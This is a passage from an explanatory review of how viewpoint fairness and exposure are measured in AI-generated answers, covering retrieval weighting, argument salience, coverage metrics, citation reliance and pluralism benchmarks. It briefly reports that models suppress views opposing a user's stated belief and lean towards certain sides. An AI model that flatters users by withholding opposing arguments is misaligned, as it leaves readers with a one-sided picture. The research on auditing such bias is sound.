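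Many of these experiments used questions with a correct answer, so their results may not apply to contested ones. The effects also range from large to almost none, and they don't suggest that models follow a general curve like the logarithmic discount for people.

Zhao, Efthymiou and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, measure the weights separately for each model. They varied the mix of left-leaning and right-leaning documents at each position and recorded which of two political answers the model chose. A simple formula predicted the results well for political questions:

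lean of the answers = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + wₖdₖ + offset.

Here d is the average lean of the documents at a position, from −1 to +1, w is the weight of that position, and the offset mainly reflects the model's own lean. Llama and Gemma gave the most weight to early documents, Qwen weighted the positions fairly evenly, and Mistral gave more weight to the beginning and the end. Qwen also had a strong left lean of its own. On a scale where −1 means always choosing the left-leaning answer, it scored −0.80 without documents and still scored −0.42 with five documents from a balanced collection.

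For questions like the zoo one, this example uses invented weights of 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 and an offset of −0.2. The negative offset represents a model that leans against zoos. Supporting documents count as +1, opposing ones as −1 and neutral ones (N) as 0.

| Order of documents | Contribution of documents | Lean of answers |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, A, B, N | +0.1 | −0.1 |
| B, A, B, A, N | −0.1 | −0.3 |
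| A, A, B, B, B | +0.2 | 0 |

The first two orders meet the same quota but produce different leans. The third gives an even result, although it contains more opposing documents than supporting ones. Zhao and colleagues use the formula to find the most relevant documents while keeping the predicted lean within 0.1 of zero. Their method closely resembles Singh and Joachims's linear program, but it uses the model's measured weights instead of a discount for human readers.

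Zhao and colleagues reduced the lean in most of their tests, but their target applies to the average over a set of questions, so individual answers can still be one-sided. Correcting for a model's own lean can also require deliberately unbalanced sources. This is reasonable if the aim is to give readers a balanced answer, but unfair to writers if they have a claim to equal exposure. It also makes the system harder to check, because someone who looked only at the list of sources would think the system was biased.

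### When one side has few documents

The experiment by Yang and colleagues suited a quota because both sides had plenty of documents. Before the additions, the debate documents were almost evenly divided, with 738 supporting and 740 opposing. The system failed to fill the quota in only 10 of 420 cases, always because it found no neutral document. On birth control, for example, a third supporting document took the empty place. The results therefore don't show how a quota performs when one side has few documents.

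Under the selection rule, if there were eight supporting zoo pages, two opposing ones and no neutral page, the system would choose two from each side and give the last place to the most relevant remaining page, which must be a supporting one. Opposing pages would rise from 20 per cent of the candidates to 40 per cent of the sources. With only one opposing page, the split would be four to one, and with none, the model would receive five supporting pages. The prompt in the experiment also told the model not to describe the documents as insufficient, so an answer couldn't warn readers that one side was missing.

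A system could search again for the missing side or tell readers that it found nothing. Zhao and colleagues retrieved documents from separate liberal and conservative collections, which ensures that both sides are included but requires someone to sort the documents beforehand. Searching further down a single list is riskier, because the only opposing pages might be barely relevant or poorly argued, and including them would not represent that side fairly.

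A side may also have few documents because its supporters rarely publish or because the evidence has refuted it, and a quota treats both cases alike. Naphade's question set was meant to cover controversial topics, but one of the examples is whether vaccines cause autism. A system with a quota would search 50 results for two documents that say yes and give them as many places as documents that say no. The system therefore has to decide whether a question is contested before applying a quota. Even for contested questions, a selection of five documents can't give any side a share between zero and 20 per cent. Matching a 95 to 5 split among specialists would take 20 documents.

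## What exposure means inside a written answer

A quota can ensure that a model receives documents from both sides, but it doesn't measure how much of the answer each side gets. In a list, a page's exposure depends on the weight given to its position. Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues (2023) point out in *GEO* that average rank suits a list of websites but not an AI answer, where mentions of sources vary in length, position and style.

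*Evaluating Generative Ad Hoc Information Retrieval* (Gienapp, Scells and colleagues, 2023) treats a written answer as a sequence of statements, each with no source, one source or several. A statement can be a phrase, a sentence or a long paragraph, so a written answer has no obvious equivalent of a single search result. Researchers also lack a tested account of how people read such answers, whereas for lists they can assume that people read down the results until they are satisfied or give up.

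### One answer, several shares

At least five features of a text could serve as units of exposure:

- inclusion: whether an argument appears at all
- words per side: how many words go to the arguments for each viewpoint
- order of first mention: which side's argument comes first
- framing: whether the text asserts an argument as a claim in its own right or raises it only to rebut it
- citation: which sources the text links to, and how many words those links support

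Suppose an assistant answers "Should zoos exist?" in ten sentences of 20 words each. It introduces the dispute in the first sentence and uses the next four to make three arguments for zoos: captive breeding, school visits and research. In sentences 6 and 7 it says that confinement harms large animals, and in sentence 8 that wild animals have a right to be free. In the last two sentences it replies that modern enclosures have solved the problem of confinement, and concludes that zoos should stay.

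The answer therefore has 80 words for zoos, 60 against, and 60 that provide structure or a verdict. Of the 60 words against, 40 present an objection that the answer raises only to rebut. Those 40 words link to a page where a zoo association describes the objection in order to answer it. The argument about the right to freedom links to an animal charity's page, and the arguments for zoos link to pages by zoos.

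| Unit | Supporters | Opponents | Supporters' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arguments raised | 3 | 2 | 60% |
| Arguments asserted | 3 | 1 | 75% |
| Words on arguments raised | 80 | 60 | 57% |
| Words on arguments asserted | 80 | 20 | 80% |
| Words linked to each side's sources | 120 | 20 | 86% |

Supporters also get the first mention. Someone who thinks each side deserves half the space would find this answer slightly unbalanced judging by the third row and badly unbalanced judging by the fourth. Both rows are accurate, but counting only asserted words ignores an objection that readers can still learn from, especially if they find the reply weak. Counting all the words gives opponents full credit for an argument that the answer presents as mistaken.

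A rebuttal may also be correct. If modern enclosures had ended the harm to large animals, the answer would be right to reject the objection, and the 80 per cent figure would partly reflect the evidence. The word counts can't show whether the rebuttal is correct. They also leave out the answer's verdict, which favours zoos but isn't part of either side's arguments.

### Measuring argument salience

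In *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses*, Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan (2026) measure all of these units except citation. Argument salience is their term for how an answer distributes emphasis among its arguments. Their reference set has 243 key points on 28 debate topics, such as school uniforms, homeschooling and assisted suicide. Of these key points, 127 are in favour of the proposals and 116 are against. A professional debater wrote them for an earlier collection.

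The researchers turned each topic into a neutral question and asked eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, Grok 4 and Kimi K3. Each model answered each question five times with no word limit and five times at each limit of 50, 100, 150, 200 and 1,000 words. Two Google models refused some questions about prostitution or sex selection, which left 6,645 responses.

Another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, judged whether each answer asserted, dismissed or omitted each key point. Coverage is the share of a topic's key points that an answer asserts. If the reference set for zoos had five arguments on each side, the example answer would assert four of the ten and dismiss one, so its coverage would be 40 per cent.

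For each key point, the researchers also record the share of the five runs in which a model asserts it. Like an entry in the matrix P for ranked lists, this share is an average over several answers and doesn't describe any single one.

Priority describes which arguments remain when the answer has to be short. It uses only the four limits from 50 to 200 words. A key point is core if the model asserts it in at least three of five runs at all four lengths, and contextual if it does so at only some of them. A point is marginal if it appears at least once but doesn't reach three runs at any length, and absent if it never appears.

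Elaboration measures space. Some words express one key point and others express several at once, so the number of words for a key point a is

S(a) = words that express only a + sum over shared phrases of (words in the phrase ÷ key points it expresses).

In "uniforms reduce bullying and improve focus", the word "uniforms" is part of two key points, so it counts as half a word for each. A key point's share of the text is S(a) divided by the length of the answer. Connecting words, hedges such as "some argue", and arguments outside the reference set don't count towards any key point.

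Position is the side that the first argument supports. Assertion asymmetry is how much each side's share of the space changes when only asserted arguments are counted. In the zoo example, the supporters' share rises from 57 to 80 per cent.

### What the eight models emphasised

No model covered more than 58.4 per cent of the key points, even with a limit of 1,000 words. Length explains much of the difference between models. Under that limit, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 881 words on average and Grok 4 wrote 280, and their coverage differed by 8.7 percentage points. Among answers of similar length, up to 500 words, the models' coverage was much closer. It was 25 to 33 per cent in answers of up to 100 words and 42 to 50 per cent in answers of 300 to 500 words.

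Low coverage doesn't necessarily mean an answer is biased or even incomplete. For example, the key points on marriage include both "marriage makes people happy" and "marriage makes the couple closer", and a reader who gets one loses little by missing the other. But an answer can also cover half the key points by including every argument on one side and none on the other.

Between 13 and 22 per cent of key points were core, depending on the model, and between 26 and 35 per cent were absent from all the short answers. Models whose choice of arguments varied more between runs had fewer core points, so Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan treat the size of the core as a sign of how consistent a model is, not of how selective it is.

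To compare the sides across topics, they placed arguments on a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian and an economic axis from left to right. Nineteen topics involve the social axis and nine the economic one. They calculated a model's tilt by counting libertarian or left-wing arguments as positive and the others as negative. The reference set has 89 libertarian arguments to 83 authoritarian ones and 41 left-wing arguments to 36 right-wing ones, so a model that treated every argument alike would have a tilt of 0.040 on the social axis and 0.063 on the economic one.

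| Average over eight models | Social tilt | Above baseline | Economic tilt | Above baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priority | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Elaboration | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.25 |

By both measures, every model leaned further towards the libertarian and left-wing arguments than the baseline did. Coverage showed the same pattern, except that Grok 4 was 0.048 below the economic baseline. The choice of unit affects the conclusion, because the models' lean is larger on social questions when measured by priority and larger on economic questions when measured by space.

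On average, 62.5 per cent of answers opened with a libertarian argument and 57.3 per cent with a left-wing one. If openings were drawn at random from the key points, those figures would be about 52 and 53 per cent, so left-wing arguments came first only slightly more often than chance would predict. For Grok 4 and Qwen3.7-Plus, that difference was within the ordinary variation between runs.

Some of these openings present an argument only to rebut it. The models dismissed 9.6 per cent of authoritarian openings compared with 2.0 per cent of libertarian ones, and 5.4 per cent of right-wing openings compared with 2.4 per cent of left-wing ones. Counting only asserted arguments therefore moved the social split further towards the libertarian side for every model. The economic split shifted less, and for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 it moved slightly to the right.

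An individual answer can differ from the average. In one 200-word answer on capital punishment, Grok 4 raised arguments on both sides but dismissed two arguments for abolition. An audit that measured only inclusion would have counted both of the dismissed arguments.

Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan say that the tilts they report are not absolute measures of political bias. The results depend on a fixed list of arguments and 28 English-language topics from one collection. Two language models assigned the political labels, which the researchers checked by hand. The study doesn't assess whether the emphasised arguments are sound or whether the emphasis affects readers. Its baseline assumes that every listed argument is due the same emphasis.

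The judge agreed with two human annotators about as well as they agreed with each other. Agreement was lowest for dismissed arguments, at 80 and 82 per cent between the judge and each annotator and 78 per cent between the annotators. In a short answer, one uncertain label can change the result a great deal. If a judge labelled the confinement objection in the zoo answer as asserted before the reply to it, the supporters' share of asserted words would fall from 80 to 57 per cent.

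The measures also omit which side an answer's verdict favours. Sentences that recommend or conclude something made up from 10 per cent of the text for Grok 4 to 23 per cent for Qwen3.7-Plus. If a sentence both restates an argument and takes a position, the method classes it as a conclusion and counts its words for neither side. An answer could therefore split its argument words evenly and still conclude that one side is right.

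### Equal Coverage and Coverage Parity

Argument salience doesn't account for where the arguments came from. When a system writes from retrieved documents, an auditor can instead check how well the answer represents the documents on each side. *Coverage-based Fairness in Multi-document Summarization* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposes two measures for this. It defines a document's coverage as the share of the summary's sentences that the document supports, which differs from how Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan use the term.

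A language model first splits the summary into simple sentences, each with one fact. A second program estimates the probability that each document supports each sentence. For document i, the average of these probabilities over all the sentences is pᵢ. The average over all documents is p, and the average over the documents on side k is p(k). With K sides, Equal Coverage is

EC = (|p(1) − p| + |p(2) − p| + … + |p(K) − p|) / K.

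Suppose a model summarises the six zoo pages in ten simple sentences. On average, a supporting page backs five of them and an opposing page backs three. Then p(1) is 0.5, p(2) is 0.3 and p is 0.4, so EC is (0.1 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.1. An EC of zero means both sides' pages have the same average coverage, and a higher score means less equal treatment.

Coverage Parity looks for a consistent lean across many summaries. It takes the difference pᵢ − p for every document, keeps the sign, and averages the differences for each side over the whole collection:

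CP = (|average difference for side 1| + … + |average difference for side K|) / K.

If a second summary favours the opponents by as much as the first favours the supporters, the average EC stays at 0.1, while CP falls to zero. If both favour the supporters by the same amount, CP is also 0.1. A CP of zero therefore protects an individual reader no more than equal average exposure across randomly drawn lists does.

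Equal Coverage is a version of equal average exposure that uses supported sentences in place of position weights. Unlike a position in a ranking, a single sentence can represent many documents, so Equal Coverage can require quite unequal space for the two sides. Suppose eight supporting pages all make the breeding argument, while one opposing page discusses suffering and another discusses cost. A summary with one sentence on each argument has an EC of zero, because every page supports one of the three sentences. The eight supporting pages get one sentence between them, the same as a single page would, because they repeat one argument. The opponents get two thirds of the sentences with a fifth of the pages, because their pages make different arguments.

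Li and colleagues designed Equal Coverage this way because the usual proportional measure, which checks whether the mix in a summary matches the mix in its documents, rewards repetition. They tested Equal Coverage on 25 summaries of product reviews for which the two measures disagreed about fairness. Human judgements agreed with Equal Coverage in 17 cases and with the proportional measure in eight.

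A low EC score can still be misleading. Sentences copied at random from news articles that supported or opposed a claim scored 0.018, while summaries of the articles by 13 language models scored between 0.112 and 0.142. A likely reason is that few documents support a randomly chosen sentence, so coverage is low for both sides and the difference between them is small. Auditors should therefore report average coverage alongside EC.

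All 13 models over-represented supporting documents when they summarised tweets and opposing documents when they summarised news. An audit on tweets is therefore weak evidence of how a system will lean when its answers are based on news articles.

Li, Zhang and Chaturvedi (2025), in *Improving Fairness of Large Language Models in Multi-document Summarization*, trained three small models on pairs of fairer and less fair summaries. The training reduced consistent lean across summaries, measured by Coverage Parity, by 62 to 73 per cent, but reduced unevenness within individual summaries, measured by Equal Coverage, by only 12 to 21 per cent.

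### Cited sources and used sources

A link shows that an answer cites a source, but not how much the answer relies on it. In *Answer Bubbles*, Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) compared citation with reliance in AI search systems. They ran 11,000 real Google queries from 11 subject areas through five systems: GPT-4o mini with and without web search, Perplexity's search with a Grok model, Google's AI Overviews, and ordinary Google Search.

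They adapted Li and colleagues' measures to compare individual sources and types of source instead of viewpoints, using a sample of 1,100 queries for each system. A source's coverage differed from the mean for its answer by an average of 16 percentage points for GPT with search and 18 for Google's summaries and Perplexity.

The clearest gap was for forums and social media sites such as Reddit and Quora. Google's summaries cited them, but their pages' coverage was 22 percentage points below the average for sources in the same answer. Average coverage in Google's summaries was about 45 per cent, so a typical forum page supported roughly half as much of the text as other sources did. Coverage of Wikipedia pages was 5 points above average in Google's summaries and 10 points above in Perplexity's.

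Page length may explain part of the forum gap. Short sources had much lower coverage in all three search-based systems. A brief forum post can't support as many facts as an encyclopedia article, even if the model treats both fairly. The researchers also couldn't retrieve every cited page.

Answers from systems that searched the web contained less hedging. Words such as "maybe" and "perhaps" made up 2.5 per cent of GPT's text without search, 1.5 per cent with search, and 1.0 per cent of Google's summaries. Perplexity's answers, at 2.2 per cent, were close to GPT without search. Words that express certainty also became rarer, but by a smaller proportion, from 1.0 per cent in GPT without search to 0.7 with search and 0.5 in Google's summaries, so the answers were not more emphatic overall. Google's summaries also come from a different model, so search may not be the cause of that difference.

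These queries came from a collection of factual searches from around 2018, many about songs, films and sports, and most weren't contested. The study also didn't measure stance or ideology, so it doesn't show that any viewpoint lost exposure. But it does show that an auditor can't tell which sources an answer used from its citations. If opponents of zoos wrote mostly on forums and supporters mostly on institutional websites, this kind of gap would weaken the opponents' case even if the answer linked to each side equally often.

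### Position-adjusted word count

The most common formula for exposure in AI answers comes from generative engine optimisation, the practice of making websites more visible in them. Aggarwal and colleagues start with word count, which is the number of words in the sentences that cite a source divided by the number of words in the answer. If a sentence cites two sources, each gets half its words. Position-adjusted word count gives earlier sentences more weight:

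visibility = sum over sentences citing the source of (words × e^(−position / number of sentences)) / words in the answer.

In an answer of ten sentences, the first has a weight of 0.90 and the tenth has a weight of 0.37, so the first counts about 2.5 times as much as the tenth. On the logarithmic curve for search results, the first result counts about 3.5 times as much as the tenth.

In the zoo answer, sentences 2 to 7 cite supporting pages and sentence 8 cites the animal charity. By plain word count, the supporting pages have a visibility of 60 per cent and the charity 10 per cent. The adjustment lowers these figures to 39 and 4.5 per cent, which raises the ratio between them from 6:1 to almost 9:1.

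If an auditor applied the same weights to viewpoints, the supporters' share of the argument words would rise from 57 to 65 per cent. If the three opposing sentences came before the four supporting ones, their share would instead be 49 per cent, so the order of the paragraphs would decide which side appeared to have the advantage.

A lot depends on this exponential curve, which has little support. Aggarwal and colleagues justify it with studies of clicks on search results, but those clicks tend to follow a power law instead. Clicks on links are also a poor guide to the effect of paragraph order. Reporting plain word counts and the order of first mention separately would avoid the problem.

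Researchers continue to use the formula. *Query Implied Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) uses it as the main objective measure, and *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively* (2025) reports word count, position and the combined value side by side. *Generative Engine Optimization Creates Underexamined Risks* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes visibility in AI answers as a matter of inclusion and framing. But the formula doesn't measure framing, so a page that an answer cites only to refute gets the same credit as one it endorses.

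Publishers can also change their visibility without changing their position on an issue. In experiments by Aggarwal and colleagues, adding statistics, quotations and references to a web page raised its visibility by up to about 40 per cent. A zoo with a marketing department could therefore get more words in an answer than a small animal charity that makes an equally good case.

### Who gets the citations

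Another approach counts an answer's links and ignores its text. Alipour, Kargar and Zihayat (2026), in *When Attention Becomes Exposure in Generative Search*, treat the list of sources beside an answer as an allocation of exposure. They studied 44 organisations in Web3, a blockchain-based sector where organisations reward people for promoting them on the social network X. A commercial leaderboard ranks these promoters by prominence, and the researchers checked whether AI search systems cited the most prominent ones more often.

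The researchers asked three questions about each organisation and calculated each promoter's share of the citations. They measured advantage as the average share of the ten highest-ranked promoters minus the average share of those ranked 51st or lower. This gap was 4.3 percentage points for Grok and 4.8 for Perplexity. When the researchers restricted Grok to posts on X, its gap rose to 7.2 points.

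Prominent promoters may get more citations because they write more or better posts, so the gap doesn't prove that the systems favour fame itself. The study also weights every citation equally, which Alipour and colleagues acknowledge measures only potential exposure. This limitation is important because so few people click the links in AI summaries.

The method of access also changed the results. GPT, Gemini and Perplexity cited nothing from X when queried through their APIs, even on request, but Perplexity's website did cite posts from X. Auditors usually prefer APIs because they are easier to automate, but in this case an API would have shown them different sources from the ones users saw.

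Alipour and colleagues warn that such concentration could narrow the diversity of viewpoints, but they didn't measure viewpoints. Exposure for sources and exposure for viewpoints can vary independently. An answer that cites ten different zoos spreads exposure widely among sources but gives it all to one side. A single balanced encyclopedia article could supply every argument in an answer, giving both viewpoints fair exposure through one publisher.

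### Which units behave like rank

Inclusion works much like a cut-off in a ranked list, since an argument left out of an answer is like a page ranked too low for anyone to see. Priority under shortening is closer to rank itself, because an argument that stays in a 50-word answer is like a page that stays in the top two when the list gets shorter. But priority describes what a model tends to do across many answers, so a single text doesn't show which of its arguments the model would have dropped first.

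The order in which an answer first mentions each viewpoint corresponds directly to rank in a list. Researchers could measure it with the tools they use for ranked lists, but they would need to find out how much attention readers give to each position in a paragraph. Citations are also comparable to search results, because both can lead readers to a source. However, a citation is attached to a source rather than a viewpoint, and it can appear beside a sentence that rejects the source's argument.

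The number of words given to each side has no close counterpart in ranked lists. Search results get roughly similar space on the page, and whoever wrote each document chose its length. In a written answer, the model controls how much space each argument gets, so a side can come first and still get one sentence out of ten. Position weights can't capture this because they assume that items differ only in position.

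Framing has even less of an equivalent in a ranked list. A ranking system can place a page that opposes zoos near the bottom, but it can't rewrite the page so that its argument appears only as a mistake. A ranked list also doesn't end with a paragraph telling the reader which result was right.

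## Where writing an answer differs from ranking a fixed set

Fair-ranking methods rely on five assumptions:

- The items exist before anyone asks the question.
- An item's content stays the same wherever the system places it.
- Attention is a fixed total that the items divide.
- Each item stands on its own.
- A random order is fair on average.

These fit a list of ten links fairly well but a written answer much less well. A designer can restore some of them by changing how the system produces the answer.

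### Viewpoints the model leaves out or makes up

If a search engine drops every page that opposes zoos from its results, an auditor can still find those pages in the index. When a language model omits a viewpoint, the auditor has no such index to check. The model can also present a viewpoint that nobody holds. Retrieval-augmented generation gives the system a fixed set of documents, but Zhao and colleagues point out that fairness should apply to the answer rather than to the documents, which matter because they influence it.

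Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of 70 works, separate omission from invention with two measures. Let H be the set of viewpoints that people support and M the set that the model presents:

coverage = viewpoints in both H and M / viewpoints in H

validity = viewpoints in both H and M / viewpoints in M

Suppose people hold four views on the future of zoos: close them all, keep only those that breed endangered species, keep them but ban large animals such as elephants, or leave things as they are. An assistant presents every view except the ban on large animals, and adds a proposal to open zoos only at night, which nobody has made. The answer includes three of the four real views, so its coverage is 3/4, and three of the four views it presents are real, so its validity is also 3/4.

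Either measure is easy to satisfy alone. An answer with 20 proposals that include all four real views has a coverage of 4/4 but a validity of only 4/20. An answer that presents just one real view has a validity of 1/1 but a coverage of only 1/4.

Repetition can distort both coverage and validity. If the assistant added "end the keeping of wild animals" to "close all zoos", a careless judge might count four matches. Coverage would rise to 4/4 and validity to 4/5, though the answer would still omit the ban on large animals. Wu and Bodhwani therefore recommend removing duplicates before counting. Language models may not do this reliably, since *PERSPECTRA* (2026), a test built from online debates, found that they overestimate the number of distinct viewpoints.

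### Evidence from human and machine essays

*Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compares essays by people and by language models on the same disputed questions. The human essays were 1,039 short pieces from 195 New York Times debates and 448 longer ones from 61 Boston Review forums. Five models, one each from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and MiniMax families, wrote 23,381 essays under three conditions. In the first, a model received only the question. In the second, it had to write a set of essays that differed as widely as possible. In the third, it received one person's main argument, background and tone and wrote on that person's behalf.

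Another model extracted each essay's main argument and judged whether pairs of arguments substantially overlapped. It agreed with each of two human annotators on 93 per cent of a sample of pairs.

In the New York Times debates, 65.3 per cent of people's main arguments were unique within their debate, compared with 3.4 per cent of the models' when they received only the question. In a debate on whether Americans were too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models typically argued for keeping essential hygiene but giving up the pursuit of total sterility. Two of the nine human writers took that position.

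This comparison probably exaggerates the gap. The researchers chose one representative argument for each model, which left out the model's less typical arguments, but counted every person separately. The editors may also have invited people because they disagreed.

Asking the models for variety is a better test of coverage and validity. When asked for it, each model produced between 50 and 55 per cent of the distinct human arguments, and between 48 and 60 per cent of its own arguments matched a human one. Together, the five models covered 73.9 per cent of the human arguments. They produced 98.1 per cent of the arguments that several people had made, but only 67.8 per cent of those that one person had made.

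Coverage of one half may be no worse than another group of people would have achieved. Each debate had about five writers, and only about 35 per cent of their arguments matched one from another writer in the same debate, so five new writers might also have missed many of them.

Low validity is equally hard to interpret. One model generated the argument that Americans are careful about hygiene in private but careless in public. None of the nine writers said this, but some Americans very probably believe it.

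### Who writes the reference set

Both measures need a reference set, the list of viewpoints that stands for H. If the people who compiled the zoo list had missed the ban on large animals, the same answer's coverage would have been 3/3. If they had listed all four views and also that of a small group campaigning for night-time zoos, the answer's coverage would have been 4/5 and its validity 4/4. An auditor with only the list can't tell an invented view from a real one that the compilers missed.

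Researchers have used very different sources. Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan took their key points from a professional debater. Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, relied on the judgements of a representative sample of Americans. *PERSPECTRA* combines structured arguments from the debate site Kialo with discussions from Reddit. A debater's list is likely to be tidy and omit what people say less elegantly. Reddit records what people say unprompted, but its users are disproportionately male.

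Geography is another gap. Of the works that Wu and Bodhwani identified as testing viewpoint coverage against human evidence, none used the views of a particular country or subgroup as its reference. A list of American views could omit a view that is common in India but rare in the United States, and an assistant scored against that list would not be marked down for leaving the view out of its answers to Indian users.

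Reference sets also go out of date. The New York Times series ended in 2018, so Kim and colleagues excluded questions whose answers change within about a year. This made the comparison fairer to both sides, but it removed the debates where an old list distorts scores most. If a new law let zoos keep only rescued animals, people would soon hold views about it that no earlier list contained. An assistant would then score lower on validity for discussing the law, but could still score perfectly against the old list if it ignored the law.

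One remedy is to date each reference set and rebuild it regularly. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) avoids predefined categories by comparing a model's texts directly with individual human responses. But those responses must also be recent, and someone still has to choose whom to ask.

### Arguments written for their place

Swapping two pages in a ranked list changes their exposure without changing their text. If a designer tells a model to present the case against zoos first, however, the model writes a new answer. That case may set out the problem the rest of the answer discusses if it comes first, but shrink to an objection to the case for zoos if it comes second, so comparing the two answers can't separate the effect of order from the effect of content.

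A model can also weaken one side's case without shortening it. Kim and colleagues examined the supporting reasons in essays that shared a main argument. In essays written by people, 41.0 per cent of these reasons were unique, compared with 9.1 per cent for models given only the question and 22.9 per cent for models set up to vary their essays.

People also often gave reasons that named a particular case or remedy, such as bicycle lanes physically separated from cars, while the models more often cited unnamed research, abstract concepts and compromises between interests. On the zoo question, a campaigner might describe one elephant and the size of its enclosure, while a model might write that critics have concerns about large animals. Both would count as the confinement argument in a measure of coverage, but the model's version gives an undecided reader much less to consider.

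Even when one model was told to write on behalf of different people in the same debate, on average only 18.4 per cent of its supporting reasons were unique.

An even split between the sides can hide the weakness. In debates with two clear sides, asking the models for variety brought the share of supporting essays to 49.6 per cent, close to the human share of 49.7 per cent. But 66.4 per cent of the models' essays took a strong stance, compared with 76.1 per cent of the human essays.

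Kim and colleagues measured variety rather than quality, and a specific argument isn't always better. An argument about one elephant may rest on an unusual case, while a general claim can apply to every zoo. When a person and a model made the same main argument, an automatic judge of argument quality rated the model's essay better in 96 per cent of debates. Automatic judges have biases, so this doesn't settle whether a hedged case persuades people less.

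A designer can reduce the problem by giving the model texts in which opponents make their own case, which the models in this experiment didn't have. The system could also write each side's case separately and then join the two without rewriting them. It could then change their order without changing the wording, but neither case would respond to the other.

### Arguments that answer one another

Even in a ranked list, the attention an item gets depends partly on its neighbours. *Understanding and Mitigating the Effect of Outliers in Fair Ranking* (2021) reports an eye-tracking study in which people paid more attention to items that visibly differed from those around them. A single opposing headline among nine supporting ones might therefore get more attention than its position predicts. *Fairness of Exposure in Light of Incomplete Exposure Estimation* proposes shuffling items between rankings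 so that none appears where its neighbours disturb the expected pattern of attention.

Reordering a ranked list can make exposure fairer because a page keeps its meaning when it moves, but the sentences in a written answer often depend on each other. The sentence "modern enclosures have solved this problem" makes no sense without the objection before it, and the objection is more persuasive without the reply. This dependence is often useful, because an undecided reader needs to know how each side answers the other. An auditor could count how many of each side's arguments the answer rebuts, and check across many answers whether the same side usually gets the final reply.

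A system that counts such exchanges has to recognise them. In *PERSPECTRA*, models misclassified concessions, in which a writer grants a point before arguing against it. An opponent of zoos who writes "zoos have saved some species, but the animals suffer too much" has conceded a point but still opposes zoos. A system that read this as support would count it for the wrong side.

Answers from different assistants are also less independent than pages by different authors. In the cleanliness debate, someone who asked all five models would probably have got much the same argument five times, and might have taken the agreement as confirmation.

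The methods that companies use to train and test models could make this worse. Kim and colleagues used six automatic evaluators to compare essays containing common arguments with essays containing unique ones. Two of the six were reward models, which are trained on human preferences to score a model's texts. Each evaluator favoured the common arguments in 59 to 75 per cent of debates. Using such scores as rewards in training could make a model present rare arguments even less often.

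### Attention without a fixed total

Exposure methods divide attention among the ranked items. *FARA* (2023) describes total exposure as a limited resource that a ranking system should divide fairly. On the logarithmic curve, the six positions for zoo pages have a total weight of 3.305 however the pages are ordered, so one side can gain exposure only if the other loses the same amount.

An assistant can lengthen its answer. Suppose a short answer has 50 words for zoos and 50 against, while a long one has 300 for and 100 against. The opponents' share falls from 50 to 25 per cent, but they get twice as many words, which may be enough to explain an argument that there was only room to name in the short answer. The long answer is worse for them when measured by share, but it may well be better for a reader who wants to understand their case.

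The best defence of a fixed budget is that readers have limited time, even if answers can be any length. Someone who stops after 100 words of the long answer may have read nothing against zoos. Auditors can account for this by comparing answers of the same length, as Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan did with their word limits, and by reporting each side's word count alongside its share.

An assistant that refuses to answer passes any test of equal shares, just as a broadcaster that ignored a dispute would. A minimum number of words for each side would prevent this. Auditors should also ask the model for each side's best case separately, because it might write one and refuse to write the other.

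Follow-up questions make the total even harder to define. If a reader asks for more about confinement, the assistant may add another 200 words of the opponents' case, and the balance of the first answer then matters less. But people can only ask about arguments they have heard of, so naming an argument in the first answer may matter more than giving it a particular share of the space.

### When the reader reveals an opinion

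Users often reveal what they think when they ask a follow-up question. Mundada, Surana and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*, found that models cover fewer viewpoints when given the user's belief. Their method, PluralEval, splits Reddit comments into single opinions, groups those that express the same view, and checks which groups a model's answers include. The data come from about 1,200 discussions of economics, politics and everyday moral conflicts.

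The models suppressed views that opposed the user's, so a user who mentions supporting zoos may hear less of the case against zoos. Reduced coverage of the user's own side would be easier to defend, because the user already knows that side.

Mundada and colleagues also tested whether a user's stated belief affects judgements of popularity. They asked GPT-4.1 which of two opinions on a moral conflict had received more votes on Reddit. Its accuracy fell from 77.4 to 71.2 per cent when the prompt included a biased statement of belief. A user who says that zoos are cruel might therefore get a less accurate account of how many people agree.

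The coverage scores depend on an automatic judge that agreed with people on 80 per cent of 100 pairs and mostly erred by accepting related opinions as matches. A referee raised a more important objection in the public peer review, which was that the researchers counted viewpoints across several answers, whereas a user usually reads only one. A single answer can't cover more viewpoints than the whole set and will often cover fewer.

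A question's wording can influence the answer even when the user states no belief. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) tested ten models with politically loaded wording. Swapping one side's terms for the other's moved the models' stance by an average of 0.74 points on a five-point scale, and building one side's premise into the question moved it by 1.14 points. Loaded terms alone reversed the side a model supported in 16.9 per cent of comparisons for open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, and in 4.2 per cent for closed models.

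A system could rewrite the request as a neutral question and list the viewpoints from that, then use the user's own words only in a second step, when it writes the answer. That would keep the user's opinion from influencing the list, though the opinion could still influence how the model presents each view.

### Random answers and the single reader

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines two kinds of pluralism that correspond to balance within an answer and balance across many answers. An Overton-pluralistic response contains every reasonable answer to a question. A model is distributionally pluralistic for a population if it gives each answer as often as that population does.

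Suppose 70 per cent of a population supports zoos. A model answers "yes" with supporting reasons in 70 per cent of samples, and "no" with opposing reasons in the rest. Its answers match the population's split exactly, but each answer gives only one side. Someone who asked twice in separate conversations would have a 42 per cent chance of seeing both. They would have to ask nine times to raise that chance to at least 95 per cent. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) makes the same objection to sampling, arguing that even if every opinion is legitimate, a single sample hides the plurality it should represent.

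A model that simply agrees with each user can still look fair when its answers are totalled across all users, as personalised search results can. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) therefore distinguishes the pattern of answers across all users from the answers that a person with a given view receives.

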